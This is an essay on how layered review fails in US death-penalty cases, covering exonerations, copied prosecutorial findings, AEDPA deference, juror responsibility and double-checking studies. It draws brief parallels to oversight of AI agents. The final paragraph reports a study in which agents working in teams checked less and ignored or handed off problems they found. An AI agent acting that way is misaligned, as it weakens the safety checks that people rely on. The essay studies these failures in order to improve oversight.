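Part of the drop in exonerations may have occurred because the people who left death row were more likely to be guilty than those who stayed. Many left because a court found fault only with the sentence, which is no reason to doubt their guilt, and the prisoners with the clearest proof of innocence may have been exonerated before anyone could resentence them. But for selection to explain the whole drop, innocent people would have to be about one-eighth as common among those who left.

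There is also good reason to think selection runs the other way. In October 2026 Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, commuted Toforest Johnson's sentence to life without parole, citing concerns that there was too little direct evidence to execute him. Virginia's governor once did much the same for Earl Washington, whom the state later cleared. If officials often remove the doubtful cases, innocent people are more common among those who leave death row, and the ratio understates the loss of scrutiny.

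The disputed names on the list could exaggerate the drop. But if 20% of the people exonerated under threat were guilty and all ten of the others were innocent, the ratio would rise only from 0.13 to about 0.16. The missing plea deals probably don't explain the drop either. Many prisoners accepted these deals because they faced a retrial and possibly another death sentence, so counting them would mostly add to the group under threat.

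Selection probably affects the eightfold difference, and could either inflate or shrink it, but a large fall in scrutiny remains the best explanation. Part of that fall comes from legal rules. In December 2024 President Biden commuted the sentences of 37 federal prisoners, and two of them, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, went to court to keep their death sentences. Both said they were innocent and, NBC Washington reported, believed that commutation would hurt their appeals. The judge in Agofsky's case wrote that he was "no longer under a death sentence", so the court could now choose whether to appoint him a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana later turned down Davis's request because a president doesn't need a prisoner's consent to commute a sentence.

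The two men may have overvalued the closer scrutiny they were losing, since, as The Independent pointed out, it doesn't necessarily improve a prisoner's chance of winning an appeal. Biden's commutations come closer to an experiment because they covered nearly all of federal death row at once. But if 4.1% of prisoners sentenced to death are innocent, only one or two of the 37 would be, which is too few to ever settle the question.

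Attention also seems to increase as the execution gets closer. Gershowitz, in *Rethinking the Timing of Capital Clemency*, reviewed four decades of commutations and found that in most of them the reason for mercy was already clear when the direct appeal ended. Governors and boards typically waited until days or hours before the execution to act on it. Politics may explain some of these delays, but they fit the idea that people review a decision most carefully when they are about to lose the chance to change it.

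### Two consequences for review

Encouragingly, intense scrutiny finds mistakes that ordinary scrutiny misses. Death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Capital trials may well go wrong more often than others, because police and prosecutors are under pressure to solve terrible crimes even when the evidence is weak. Still, even Cassell thinks that much of the gap between capital cases and other crimes comes from differences in how often errors are detected.

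Making a mistake slightly less final can also leave it without reviewers. A governor who doubts a prisoner's guilt and commutes the sentence to life prevents an execution. But the commutation also removes the main reason for anyone to resolve the doubt, and the prisoner will probably die in prison anyway. Jurors can do the same when they choose a sentence. In interviews with former capital jurors, lingering doubt about guilt was the strongest predictor of a vote for life. Gross and colleagues infer that innocent people must be more common among convicted capital defendants who never reach death row than among those who do.

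The designers of an AI agent could easily create the same problem. Suppose the tennis club's agent moves last year's payment records to a trash folder that empties itself after thirty days, instead of deleting them outright. The designers don't require the treasurer's approval for this step because she can get the files back. That is sensible if she checks the folder in time. If she doesn't, the records are permanently lost without her review, which the agent would have had to request before deleting them outright.

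## What each reviewing court may examine, and how far it defers

DNA testing gives outsiders a rare way to check whether appeal courts were right. When a test clears someone years after the trial, it shows that every court that upheld the conviction was wrong, and those courts' written decisions give their reasons. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) gathered the decisions about the first 200 people cleared by DNA testing in the United States, between 1989 and April 2007.

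All 200 had convictions for rape or murder. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped to convict 79% of them, and 16% had falsely confessed.

### How often courts had reversed these convictions

Courts had issued written decisions in 133 of the 200 cases and had reversed the convictions in 18 of those (14%). New juries convicted 12 of the 18 people again, and DNA cleared the other six before their retrials. Another 93 people got no relief from the courts.

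To find out whether 14% was unusual, Garrett took the 121 people who had not received death sentences and matched each one with a randomly chosen case. The matched case had the same charges and came from the same state and period, but nobody had done a DNA test. Courts had reversed 11 of the 121 innocent people's convictions (9%) and 12 of the 121 in the comparison group (10%). Bayes' rule shows what follows if the two rates are really equal:

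odds of innocence after a reversal = odds before × P(reversed | innocent) ÷ P(reversed | guilty)

Suppose 4 in 100 convicted people are innocent. If courts reverse the convictions of innocent and guilty people equally often, 4 in 100 of the people who win reversals are innocent too, so a reversal is no evidence of whether the person committed the crime. This holds even though the comparison group probably included some innocent people. If courts reverse 9% of innocent people's convictions and 9% of a mixed group's, they must also reverse 9% of guilty people's.

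The true rates may differ. With so few reversals, an innocent person's chance of winning one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times that of the comparison group. Garrett's 200 also exclude innocent people who won a reversal and went free without a DNA test, so the figures omit some of the courts' successes. Still, they show that ordinary review missed most of these innocent people, and they give no clear sign that it could tell them apart from the comparison group.

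The record looks better in capital cases. Courts had reversed the convictions of seven (58%) of the 12 innocent people who were sentenced to death and had written decisions in their cases. Garrett compares this with the 68% reversal rate found by Liebman and colleagues, but that rate also counts cases where only the sentence was overturned. Only about 31 to 38 of every 100 people sentenced to death had their conviction for murder or capital murder overturned, so innocent prisoners may have done better than others on death row, though 12 cases are too few to be sure.

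### Reading a record that contains false evidence

Direct appeals rely on the trial record. If a witness sincerely picked out the wrong man, the judges read a confident identification and usually find nothing in the record to contradict it.

The legal tests make this worse. Sixty of the 133 people argued that the evidence was too weak to convict them, and only one won a reversal on that ground. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have found the defendant guilty. The court must therefore treat a mistaken eyewitness's testimony as accurate.

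Confessions can mislead reviewing courts in a similar way. In Earl Washington's case, a federal appeals court stressed that he had supplied details of the crime without prompting. The judges had only a police investigator's account of how he came to give those details. Washington was innocent, so he couldn't have known them, and a jury in a later lawsuit found that the investigator had fabricated the confession.

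A court that finds an error in the trial may still uphold the conviction if the error was harmless. On direct appeal, *Chapman v. California* (1967) requires the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a constitutional error did not contribute to the verdict. Federal habeas courts ask whether the error had a substantial influence on the jury, which is an easier test for the state to pass.

The Supreme Court has warned judges not to turn harmless-error review into a question of whether the defendant looks guilty. In practice, harmlessness and apparent guilt are hard to separate, because an error seems less likely to have mattered when the other evidence is strong, even though that evidence may be false. Courts called errors harmless for 43 of the 133 innocent people (32%). For 21 of the 133 (16%), a court agreed that a claim had merit but still let the conviction stand. A New York court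 called the evidence against Jeffrey Deskovic "overwhelming", citing his own incriminating statements. A federal court ruled that false hair evidence against Larry Holdren was harmless even after an early DNA test had excluded him.

Judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" about as often in the innocent people's cases (10%) as in the comparison cases (8%).

### Judges who sign the prosecutors' findings

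State post-conviction review could fill the gaps in the trial record because a judge can hear new evidence. In Texas, the trial court settles disputed facts and recommends a result to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court. Each side first submits proposed findings, a numbered list of the facts and legal conclusions it wants the judge to adopt.

In *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel compared these lists with the judges' official findings in Harris County, which includes Houston and accounts for more executions than any other American county. Of the 191 contested sets of findings since 1995 with complete records, judges adopted the prosecutors' version word for word in 183 (96%). In 167, the court's ruling still carried the title of the prosecution's proposal. Of the 40 judges whose records were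 complete, 34 had adopted every finding that prosecutors gave them.

Some judges signed very quickly. One adopted 105 findings the day after prosecutors filed them. In Ray Freeney's case, the judge signed the prosecutors' extra findings 13 days before the deadline, before Freeney's lawyers had submitted their own. Another judge wrote on the order, "I think I've previously signed this." The researchers could confirm live hearings in only 25 instances, so judges usually chose between conflicting written statements without seeing anyone questioned.

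The copying is strong evidence that these judges did little reviewing, because a judge who independently weighed a hundred disputed facts would surely disagree with the prosecutors about a few of them. It can't show how many of their recommendations were wrong, since many claims by prisoners are weak and agreeing with prosecutors can be correct. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that findings a judge copies from one side still count as the court's own.

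This also happens outside Texas. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Alabama state courts adopted an 89-page order against Doyle Hamm one business day after receiving it from the attorney general's office, without removing the word "proposed" from the title.

Copied findings matter more because later courts defer to them. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to a trial judge's findings about past events, even if the judge has read only written statements. A federal court must then presume the state court's findings are correct unless the prisoner disproves them with clear and convincing evidence. A finding written by a prosecutor can therefore pass through three courts without any judge checking it against the evidence.

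An approval gate has the same weakness if the AI agent writes the summary that the reviewer reads. A second reviewer who reads only that summary adds very little.

### What federal courts may reconsider

Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act (AEDPA) in 1996. King, Cheesman and Ostrom (2007), in *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts*, say it was meant to reduce delay and make criminal judgments more final, especially in capital cases. The law gave state prisoners one year to file a federal petition, not counting time spent in state post-conviction review, and sharply restricted second petitions and new hearings.

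It also limited when a federal court can grant relief on a claim that a state court has rejected on its merits. The state ruling must have contradicted clearly established Supreme Court law, applied that law unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts, so the federal court must leave a ruling in place if it is wrong but reasonable.

*Harrington v. Richter* (2011) shows how far federal courts must defer to state courts. Joshua Richter was serving life without parole for murder in California and argued that his lawyer should have consulted experts on blood evidence. The California Supreme Court rejected his petition in one sentence, without giving reasons. A federal appeals court ruled for Richter, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that a federal judge must defer even to an unexplained ruling. The judge must work out what arguments could have supported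 the ruling, and the prisoner loses if fair-minded judges could disagree about them. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that federal habeas corpus guards against "extreme malfunctions" in state justice and does not replace ordinary appeals.

When a prisoner claims that their lawyer performed badly, the state court starts by presuming that the lawyer acted reasonably, and the federal court then presumes that the state court's decision was reasonable. Such claims were the most common reason for reversals in state post-conviction review, so this double deference affects a large share of the errors that courts used to find.

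*Shinn v. Ramirez* (2022) concerned evidence that no state court had seen. Barry Jones was on Arizona's death row for the murder of his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter. His trial lawyer had barely investigated the timing of the girl's fatal injuries, and his lawyer in state post-conviction review did not raise that failure. A federal judge held a seven-day hearing with medical experts and in 2018 ordered Arizona to retry Jones or release him.

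The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the judge should not have considered the new evidence. AEDPA generally bars such evidence when a prisoner "failed to develop" the facts in state court. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that prisoners are responsible for their post-conviction lawyers' mistakes because the Constitution doesn't guarantee them a lawyer at that stage. He added that federal retrials of old questions intrude on the states and encourage prisoners to withhold evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the result perverse because no court could hear the evidence if a prisoner had two bad lawyers in a row.

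The law has a narrow exception. A prisoner who relies on newly found facts must show that reasonable effort would not have uncovered them earlier. He must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable juror would have convicted him if the trial had respected the Constitution.

Jones left prison in 2023 anyway. The evidence that a federal court could not consider had persuaded the prosecution, and Arizona's attorney general agreed to give up the original conviction. Jones pleaded guilty to second-degree murder for failing to get the girl medical care.

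### Relief before and after 1996

Far fewer death row prisoners have won in federal court since AEDPA. In *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000-2020*, Dow and Newberry (2020) followed the 282 people who arrived on the state's death row in that period. King and colleagues sampled capital petitions from 13 busy federal districts.

| Federal cases | Won relief | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First petitions decided nationwide, 1973–1995 (Liebman and colleagues) | 237 of 599 | 40% |
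| Petitions filed 2000–2002 in 13 districts and finished by late 2006 (King and colleagues) | 33 of 267 | 12% |
| Texas prisoners who arrived on death row 2000–2019 (Dow and Newberry) | 1 of 151 | 0.7% |

The middle row leaves out 95 petitions that were still pending. Successful petitions take longer, so the final success rate was probably above 12%. But even if all 95 had succeeded, the rate would have been 35% (128 of 362), still below the old rate. An earlier national count by Dow and Eric Freedman, covering petitions filed from 2000 to early 2007, also came to about 12%. Rates varied widely by region, from under 2% in one federal circuit to around 35% in another.

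It is harder to say how much of this AEDPA caused. Texas's highest criminal court overturned only 15 of 262 death sentences on direct appeal (5.7%), compared with 41% nationally before 1996. AEDPA doesn't apply to direct appeals, so something else was keeping reversals low, though some of the gap may be specific to Texas. Across all stages, including state post-conviction review (12 of 214) and the single federal success, about 12 of every 100 Texas death sentences were overturned, compared with 68 in the earlier national data.

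Better trials could also explain the decline, if lawyers and judges learned from those reversals. Dow and Newberry, who both represent death row prisoners, doubt this. They point out that the Supreme Court repeatedly rebuked the courts handling Texas cases for reading prisoners' rights too narrowly, and conclude that those rights had become harder to enforce. They also say they can't be certain that AEDPA itself caused the decline.

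King and colleagues looked for an explanation of the fall in relief in the federal cases. The share of capital cases with an evidentiary hearing had halved, from 19% to 9.5%. Prisoners who got a hearing were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to win, other things being equal. Even if the hearings caused all of that advantage, their decline would account for only two or three percentage points of the fall.

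More surprisingly, prisoners whose claims were not subject to AEDPA's deferential standard were no more likely to win than the rest, once the researchers controlled for other factors. This is some evidence that the standard is not the only reason prisoners lose. The standard may still matter, though, because the claims it doesn't cover are often ones no state court ruled on, and those tend to face other obstacles.

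AEDPA did not make individual cases faster either. Finished capital cases took 29 months in the federal district courts, up from 15. The law offers states a quicker process if they provide adequate lawyers for post-conviction review, but none had qualified by 2007. In April 2026 the Justice Department said it would issue a rule to help states use the quicker process, according to The Standing's *DOJ Death-Penalty Expansion Package (April 2026)*.

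### Innocence as a question for governors

*Herrera v. Collins* (1993) largely stopped prisoners from winning in federal court by proving their innocence without also showing that the trial court did something wrong. Leonel Herrera was on death row in Texas for killing a police officer. About ten years after the trial, he produced sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, was the killer. Texas allowed only 30 days after sentencing to request a new trial based on new evidence.

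Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal habeas courts exist to correct violations of the Constitution, and that new evidence of innocence is not enough unless the prisoner also shows such a violation. He doubted that a second trial would be more accurate, since memories fade and witnesses die. He also found the statements Herrera submitted inconsistent and weak beside the trial evidence, which included the dying officer's identification of him. Rehnquist pointed to clemency as the remedy for cases like this, calling it the "fail safe" of the justice system. The Court assumed, without deciding, that a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence might stop an execution if the state offered no way to raise it. Texas executed Herrera four months after the ruling.

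Five of the people in Garrett's study had sought relief on the ground of innocence itself before DNA cleared them, and all five lost. No prisoner had won on that ground by 2008. It was also not the basis for any of the 33 successful petitions that King and colleagues examined, but prisoners who included new evidence of innocence were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to win on some other ground. Federal judges therefore seem to respond to signs of innocence as long as the prisoner can also show a legal error.

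### Melissa Lucio

In 2008 a Texas jury convicted Melissa Lucio of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. Prosecutors said the girl's severe head injuries came from abuse. Lucio's lawyers say Mariah fell down a steep staircase two days before she died. In 2022 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution with two days to go and sent some of her claims back to the trial court.

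In 2024 the judge who had presided over Melissa Lucio's trial issued a 62-page ruling that she was "actually innocent" (Vertuno, 2026, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*). The judge also found that the state had suppressed evidence (Runnels, 2026, *Lower court’s findings on Melissa Lucio’s innocence struck down*). Local prosecutors had conceded that evidence was withheld (Brown, 2026, *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row*).

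The Court of Criminal Appeals rejected the ruling in September 2026, over four dissents. On the claim of withheld evidence, it decided that Lucio had not shown that prosecutors kept back anything that could have changed her trial's outcome, according to *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial* (Ardary, 2026).

The court was entitled to disagree with the trial judge, who in Texas only makes a recommendation. A concession by prosecutors doesn't bind a court either, since both sides can be wrong, and withheld evidence isn't always important enough to change a verdict. But the usual argument for deferring to trial judges is that they saw the witnesses, and here the trial judge believed Lucio was innocent. Steiker and colleagues had already noticed that the same court almost always accepts trial judges' recommendations unless they favour the prisoner. They cite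 four Harris County cases in which it refused relief that the trial judge had recommended.

Lucio's lawyers plan to go to federal court. On any claim that the Texas court rejected on its merits, a federal judge will have to ask whether the rejection was unreasonable, not whether the trial judge was right. The four dissents may not help her much, because under *Richter* the state court's ruling stands if fair-minded judges could disagree about whether it was correct.

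### Marcellus Williams

Missouri executed Marcellus Williams on September 24, 2024, for murdering Felicia Gayle in her home in 1998. His former girlfriend and a man who had been in jail with him testified that he had confessed. Police found some of Gayle's belongings in his car, and he had sold a laptop taken from her house. His lawyers argued that the two witnesses wanted reward money and that hair from the scene wasn't his.

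Tests on the knife in 2016 appeared to show another man's DNA. In 2017 the governor, Eric Greitens, stopped the execution hours before it was due and appointed a board of five retired judges to investigate. The next governor, Mike Parson, dissolved the board in 2023 before it issued a report, saying more delay would leave the victim's family in limbo.

The county prosecutor then asked a court to overturn the conviction. But shortly before the hearing, new tests showed that the DNA on the knife was consistent with that of a trial prosecutor and an investigator, who had handled it without gloves. The DNA was therefore no longer evidence of another killer. Williams and the county prosecutor agreed on a no-contest plea and a life sentence, which Gayle's family supported. The judge accepted the deal, but the state attorney general objected and the Missouri Supreme Court blocked it.

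After a hearing, the same judge refused to overturn the conviction. He wrote that the remaining claims largely repeated ones courts had already rejected, and that no court had ever found Williams innocent. The Missouri Supreme Court agreed that there was no clear and convincing evidence of innocence or of a constitutional error that undermined the verdict. Parson refused clemency and also said that no jury or court had found merit in the innocence claims. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene, with three justices dissenting.

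Each of these refusals has a reasonable explanation, and Williams may well have been guilty. But Rehnquist had called clemency a fail-safe because a governor can consider what courts can't. Clemency adds much less protection when the governor relies on the courts' failure to find innocence and those courts were mostly deciding narrower questions. The board of retired judges could have examined everything afresh, but it never finished its review.

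### Reasons to defer

Prolonged review has real drawbacks. *Sanders v. Plappert* (Gibbons, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts the history of a Kentucky death sentence for two murders in 1987. The state's highest court had issued four decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused three times to take the case, and a federal district judge had ruled and then reconsidered the ruling. David Sanders's only defence at trial was insanity, so the courts were not reviewing who killed the victims. The victims' families had waited almost forty years.

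Courts also have limited time. State prisoners were filing more than 18,000 federal habeas petitions a year when King and colleagues studied them, and the average capital petition contained 28 claims. If judges reconsidered every claim anew, they would have less time for the strongest ones.

The trial court may also know more. Jurors watch a witness hesitate or contradict herself, while an appeal judge reads only the transcript. New witnesses heard twenty years later may remember little. Watching a witness might help jurors catch a liar, but it helps less with mistaken identifications, because an honest witness who picked the wrong man looks much like one who picked the right man.

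One argument for deference is that a second reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If 40 of 1,000 convictions are wrong, close to the 4.1% estimate for death sentences, a reviewer who judges afresh and is right 90% of the time will overturn 36 of the wrong convictions, but also 96 of the 960 sound ones. A deferential reviewer who acts only on clear mistakes might overturn 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the sound ones. The reviewers' rates are invented, but whenever most decisions are sound, even a good reviewer who judges afresh can overturn more right decisions than wrong ones.

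In this example, deference prevents 86 mistaken reversals but leaves 16 more innocent people convicted, a ratio of about five to one. That might be a good trade for parking fines, but it looks much worse when the innocent person faces execution and the state can usually retry anyone whose conviction a court wrongly overturns. So the case for deference weakens as decisions become harder to reverse, yet AEDPA applies the same deferential standard to death sentences as to prison terms.

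A court that defers also assumes that somebody has already looked carefully. It makes sense to trust a judge who heard the witnesses and explained her conclusions, but much less sense to trust a Harris County ruling that a judge copied from the prosecution after a day, without a hearing.

### Bodies that investigate afresh

North Carolina's Innocence Inquiry Commission, which the legislature created in 2006, has its own investigators and doesn't have to defer to earlier rulings. It can demand files from the police, compel witnesses to testify and arrange DNA tests. In return, prisoners must give up legal protections such as the right to refuse its questions. If the commission finds enough evidence, it sends the case to three judges, who can clear the person only if they all find clear and convincing evidence of innocence.

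Henry McCollum's case shows that an investigator can find new evidence that an appeal judge can't. He and his half-brother, Leon Brown, had confessed as teenagers to the rape and murder of an eleven-year-old girl. The commission tested a cigarette butt from near the scene, and the DNA matched a man who had committed a similar murder nearby. A judge freed both men in 2014, after McCollum had spent most of thirty years on death row.

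The commission considers only people who say they had no part in the crime and who have credible evidence that no court has heard. These limits probably help explain why it cleared so few people in its first decade. Some innocent applicants may also have had no evidence left to test.

Formal review bodies played a part in only 12 of 144 European exonerations, partly because many European countries don't have one. The low share therefore isn't a fair measure of how well such bodies work. A better test would take similar claims of innocence in places with and without a review body and compare how many each place resolved.

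## How reviewers behave when they know others will also check

Adding a reviewer can change how the others work. Someone who decides early may take less care because somebody else will check the decision later, and a later reviewer may accept the decision because somebody has already approved it. If both happen in the same case, each relies on care that the other didn't take.

The two problems need different remedies. Early deciders have to believe that their decisions count, and later reviewers have to form their own views before the earlier decision can influence them.

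### Bobby Caldwell's jury

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a Mississippi grocery store while robbing it. At his sentencing hearing, his lawyers asked the jurors for mercy and told them that they would decide whether he lived. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors, "Your job is reviewable." The judge overruled the defence's objection, saying the jury needed to know that a death sentence gets an automatic review, and the jury then sentenced Caldwell to death.

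The state's highest court reviewed the sentence, and its judges split four to four on whether to set it aside. A tie leaves the lower decision in place, so the sentence stood.

The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) threw out the death sentence by five votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall gave several reasons to fear that the promise of a later check would push jurors towards death:

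- Appeal judges can't do the jury's job. They can't weigh a plea for mercy from a transcript, and in Mississippi they presumed that the jury had chosen correctly. If the jurors leave the choice to the judges and the judges defer to the jurors, nobody ever decides that the defendant should die.
- Jurors who have doubts about a death sentence might still vote for one to express their disgust at the crime, trusting a court to correct them.
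- An appeal court can remove a death sentence but can't turn a life sentence into one. A juror who wants the judges to decide can therefore hand them the case only by voting for death.
- Jurors face a painful choice, so they will be glad to hear that it belongs to someone else. In a divided jury, the majority could use the promise of review to wear down the reluctant members.

Under the resulting rule, a state can't rely on a death sentence if the jury was led to believe that responsibility for it lay elsewhere. Marshall thought it enough that the Court couldn't rule out an effect from the prosecutor's remarks, so Caldwell didn't have to prove that they had changed the outcome.

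Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, read the rule more narrowly. In her view, the prosecutor was wrong to mislead the jury about how limited the review would be, but a state could still describe its appeals accurately. Her reading has had the most influence since then. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), jurors heard that the defendant was already under a death sentence for another murder, and an appeal court later overturned that earlier sentence. The Court let the new sentence stand because nobody had misled the jurors about their role. O'Connor accepted that true information might also make jurors feel less responsible, but didn't think the Constitution forbade giving it to them.

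Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Caldwell*, doubted that the jurors felt any less responsible, because the prosecutor had gone on to tell them that they had to decide the facts and determine the punishment. He also objected that the majority simply assumed that a jury with a weaker sense of responsibility is more likely to choose death.

### What jurors said about responsibility

The Capital Jury Project, which began in 1990, conducted three-to-four-hour interviews with people who had served on capital juries. In *The Capital Jury Project*, Bowers reported early results from seven states. One question was who the jurors had thought was responsible for whether the defendant lived or died.

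| Juror's view of who was responsible | All jurors (655) | Death cases (330) | Life cases (317) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly the jury | 27.2% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Mostly the jury, unless a judge or appeal court overrules it | 29.9% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Partly the jury, partly the judges who review every sentence | 24.3% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Mostly the judges, who make the final decision | 18.6% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

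Nearly three-quarters of the jurors thought they shared the responsibility with judges. Marshall was right, then, that jurors readily spread the burden.

The evidence for his claim that this leads to death sentences is weaker. Bowers emphasises the top row, where jurors in life cases were more likely to take full responsibility than jurors in death cases. The gap of 7.6 percentage points is just large enough that it would be unlikely to arise by chance if each juror were an independent observation. But the project aimed to interview four jurors from each trial, and jurors from the same trial probably gave similar answers, so the 655 interviews are weaker evidence than 655 independent ones would be.

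The bottom row does not fit Marshall's claim. If relying on later courts pushes jurors towards death sentences, the jurors who relied on them most should have come mainly from death cases. Converting the percentages into numbers of people shows that jurors from death cases made up about 44% of those who took full responsibility, 56% and 55% of the two middle groups, and only 48% of those who left the final decision to the judges.

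Another difficulty is that the interviews took place after the trials. A juror who has voted for an execution has a reason to remember the decision as shared, so the verdict may have influenced what jurors told interviewers.

Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1996) found a modest link in South Carolina. According to Blume (2008), in *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project*, they found that jurors who assigned responsibility to the judge were more likely to impose death. Jurors who liked the judge also assigned the judge more responsibility. These jurors were relying on a check that did not exist, because the trial judge there must impose whatever sentence the jury chooses.

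Many jurors also doubted that the execution would ever happen. In a sample of South Carolina jurors, 51% thought the state would execute very few of the people it sentenced to death, and only 6% thought it would execute nearly all of them (Garvey 2000, *The Emotional Economy of Capital Sentencing*). In separate interviews that Blume summarises, one juror expected that a person sentenced to death would "sit on death row and get old."

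Those jurors were not far wrong, since states have carried out only a small share of their death sentences. This is a problem for O'Connor's version of the rule, which stops prosecutors from deceiving jurors but doesn't keep jurors from taking less care because of something true.

Jurors placed responsibility mainly on the defendant and the law, not on later courts. When interviewers asked 605 jurors who was most responsible for the punishment, 46% named the defendant and 34% named the law. Only 15% named the jury or the individual juror, and fewer than 5% named the judge. A ban on misleading remarks about appeals therefore addresses a small part of the problem. Many jurors wrongly believed that the law required death once the prosecution had proved certain facts, so they had little reason to agonise over the decision.

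Comparing states gives better evidence, because the later decider's power actually differs between them. In two of the seven states, Alabama and Florida, the trial judge could override the jury's choice of sentence. About 10% of jurors there called the judge the most responsible party, compared with 2% in the five states where the jury's choice was binding. In a later study led by Bowers, as summarised by Blume, jurors in override states were also more likely to misunderstand their instructions and to rush to judgment. States differ in other ways, but one would expect people to rush if they think someone else will decide.

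### "Only a recommendation"

Indiana's judges could also override the jury, and they usually told jurors that their verdict was only a recommendation. Hoffmann (1995), in *Where's the Buck?*, used interviews with Indiana jurors to show that in most juries, all but one to four members agreed on a sentence fairly quickly. The others wanted more time. The majority then pressured them, and often its best argument was that the jury was only making a recommendation.

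One juror objected to the death penalty until the others reminded her that the judge could overturn their decision. "It seemed to clear her conscience," another juror said. A different juror knew that judges usually follow the jury, but calling the verdict a recommendation still relieved some of her guilt. A third served on a jury that recommended death, which the judge then imposed. She told the interviewer that she hadn't really thought about whether the defendant should die, because it wasn't her choice to make.

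This is very close to what Marshall predicted about divided juries. But the Indiana jurors were talking about a trial judge who could choose a different sentence, whereas Caldwell's prosecutor was describing an appeal court that would mostly defer to the jury. Indiana's jurors therefore had more reason than Caldwell's to feel that the decision was not entirely theirs.

The prospect of a later decision sometimes pushed jurors towards death, but one jury worked harder because it didn't trust the judge who would decide next. The jurors all wanted a life sentence but disagreed about whether the killings were intentional. They feared the judge might choose death if they failed to agree, so they argued for hours and reached a compromise that let them recommend life.

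In another case, a juror would convict only if she played no part in a death sentence. The jury found the defendant guilty and recommended a life sentence, although another juror thought that almost everyone else would have voted for death. He said they strongly hoped the judge would impose a death sentence anyway, and the judge did.

Hoffmann chose these quotations as typical and doesn't say how many jurors gave each kind of answer. He also says the interviews can't show how a weaker sense of responsibility affects the sentence. They do show how it can happen. Few of these jurors stopped thinking about the case because a judge would review it. The promise of a later decision mostly swayed jurors who still had doubts, whose views are the most important ones for a review to include.

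### Why appeal courts mostly agree with the court below

A later reviewer starts with someone else's answer, and federal courts of appeals uphold roughly nine in ten of the decisions they review. Guthrie and George (2005) call this the affirmance effect in *The Futility of Appeal* and look for its causes in economics, political science and psychology.

Judges uphold decisions partly because the law requires them to defer. A judge who has to defer will uphold some decisions she would have made differently, so we can't tell from those rulings how carefully she read the case.

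Weak appeals also explain much of the high rejection rate. The losing side decides whether to appeal, and a person facing a long prison term has little to lose by trying, especially if the state pays for the lawyer. A court that receives mostly weak appeals should reject most of them. The U.S. Supreme Court chooses its own cases and reverses most of the decisions it agrees to hear. Its justices tend to pick cases where something looks wrong, and they probably aren't more sceptical by nature than other judges.

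The psychological explanation is that people prefer to leave an existing decision in place. They tend to feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow by doing nothing. An earlier answer can also act as an anchor, from which people adjust too little. An appeal judge who reads that a jury found the defendant guilty may see the rest of the file as evidence of guilt.

Anchoring is plausible, but affirmance rates are poor evidence for it because the other two causes would produce high rates without it. A proper test would give judges identical case files and tell only half of them what the trial court had decided. Judges can overcome any anchoring, as state courts did when they overturned many death sentences on direct appeal before 1996.

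### Double checks outside the courts

Experiments can better separate these causes because the researchers know where the errors are. In psychology, social loafing is people's tendency to put in less effort when a group shares responsibility for a result.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this with a simulated control-room job. Volunteers watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Those who believed a partner was watching the same system cross-checked it less often and found roughly a quarter fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person. Unlike appeals judges, the volunteers had no legal duty to defer and did not have to review many weak appeals, so the most likely explanation is that they relied on each other.

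In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked alone, and the other half worked on boards that a robot had already inspected and could see which defects it had marked. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people following the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so the people following the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. If that is right, a record of what a reviewer opened or scrolled through is weak evidence that she checked it.

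Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse hears or sees that answer beforehand ("that's five millilitres, right?") and confirms it.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. The rules required a double check for about 3,600 of those doses. Only about 1% of these got an independent check, while more than nine in ten got a primed one, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Errors were about as common in doses with a primed check as in doses that only one nurse checked despite the rule.

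The study shows how easily a rule that requires two checkers can turn into one nurse checking and another agreeing. The observers saw too few independent checks to show how well those work. Results were better when nurses chose to ask for a second check that the rules didn't require, and those doses had fewer errors than single-checked ones. Nurses may have asked when something seemed odd, which would have given the second nurse a real question to answer. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so differences between the nurses or the medicines could also explain the result.

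### Teams of AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can show a similar pattern. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or handed it off.

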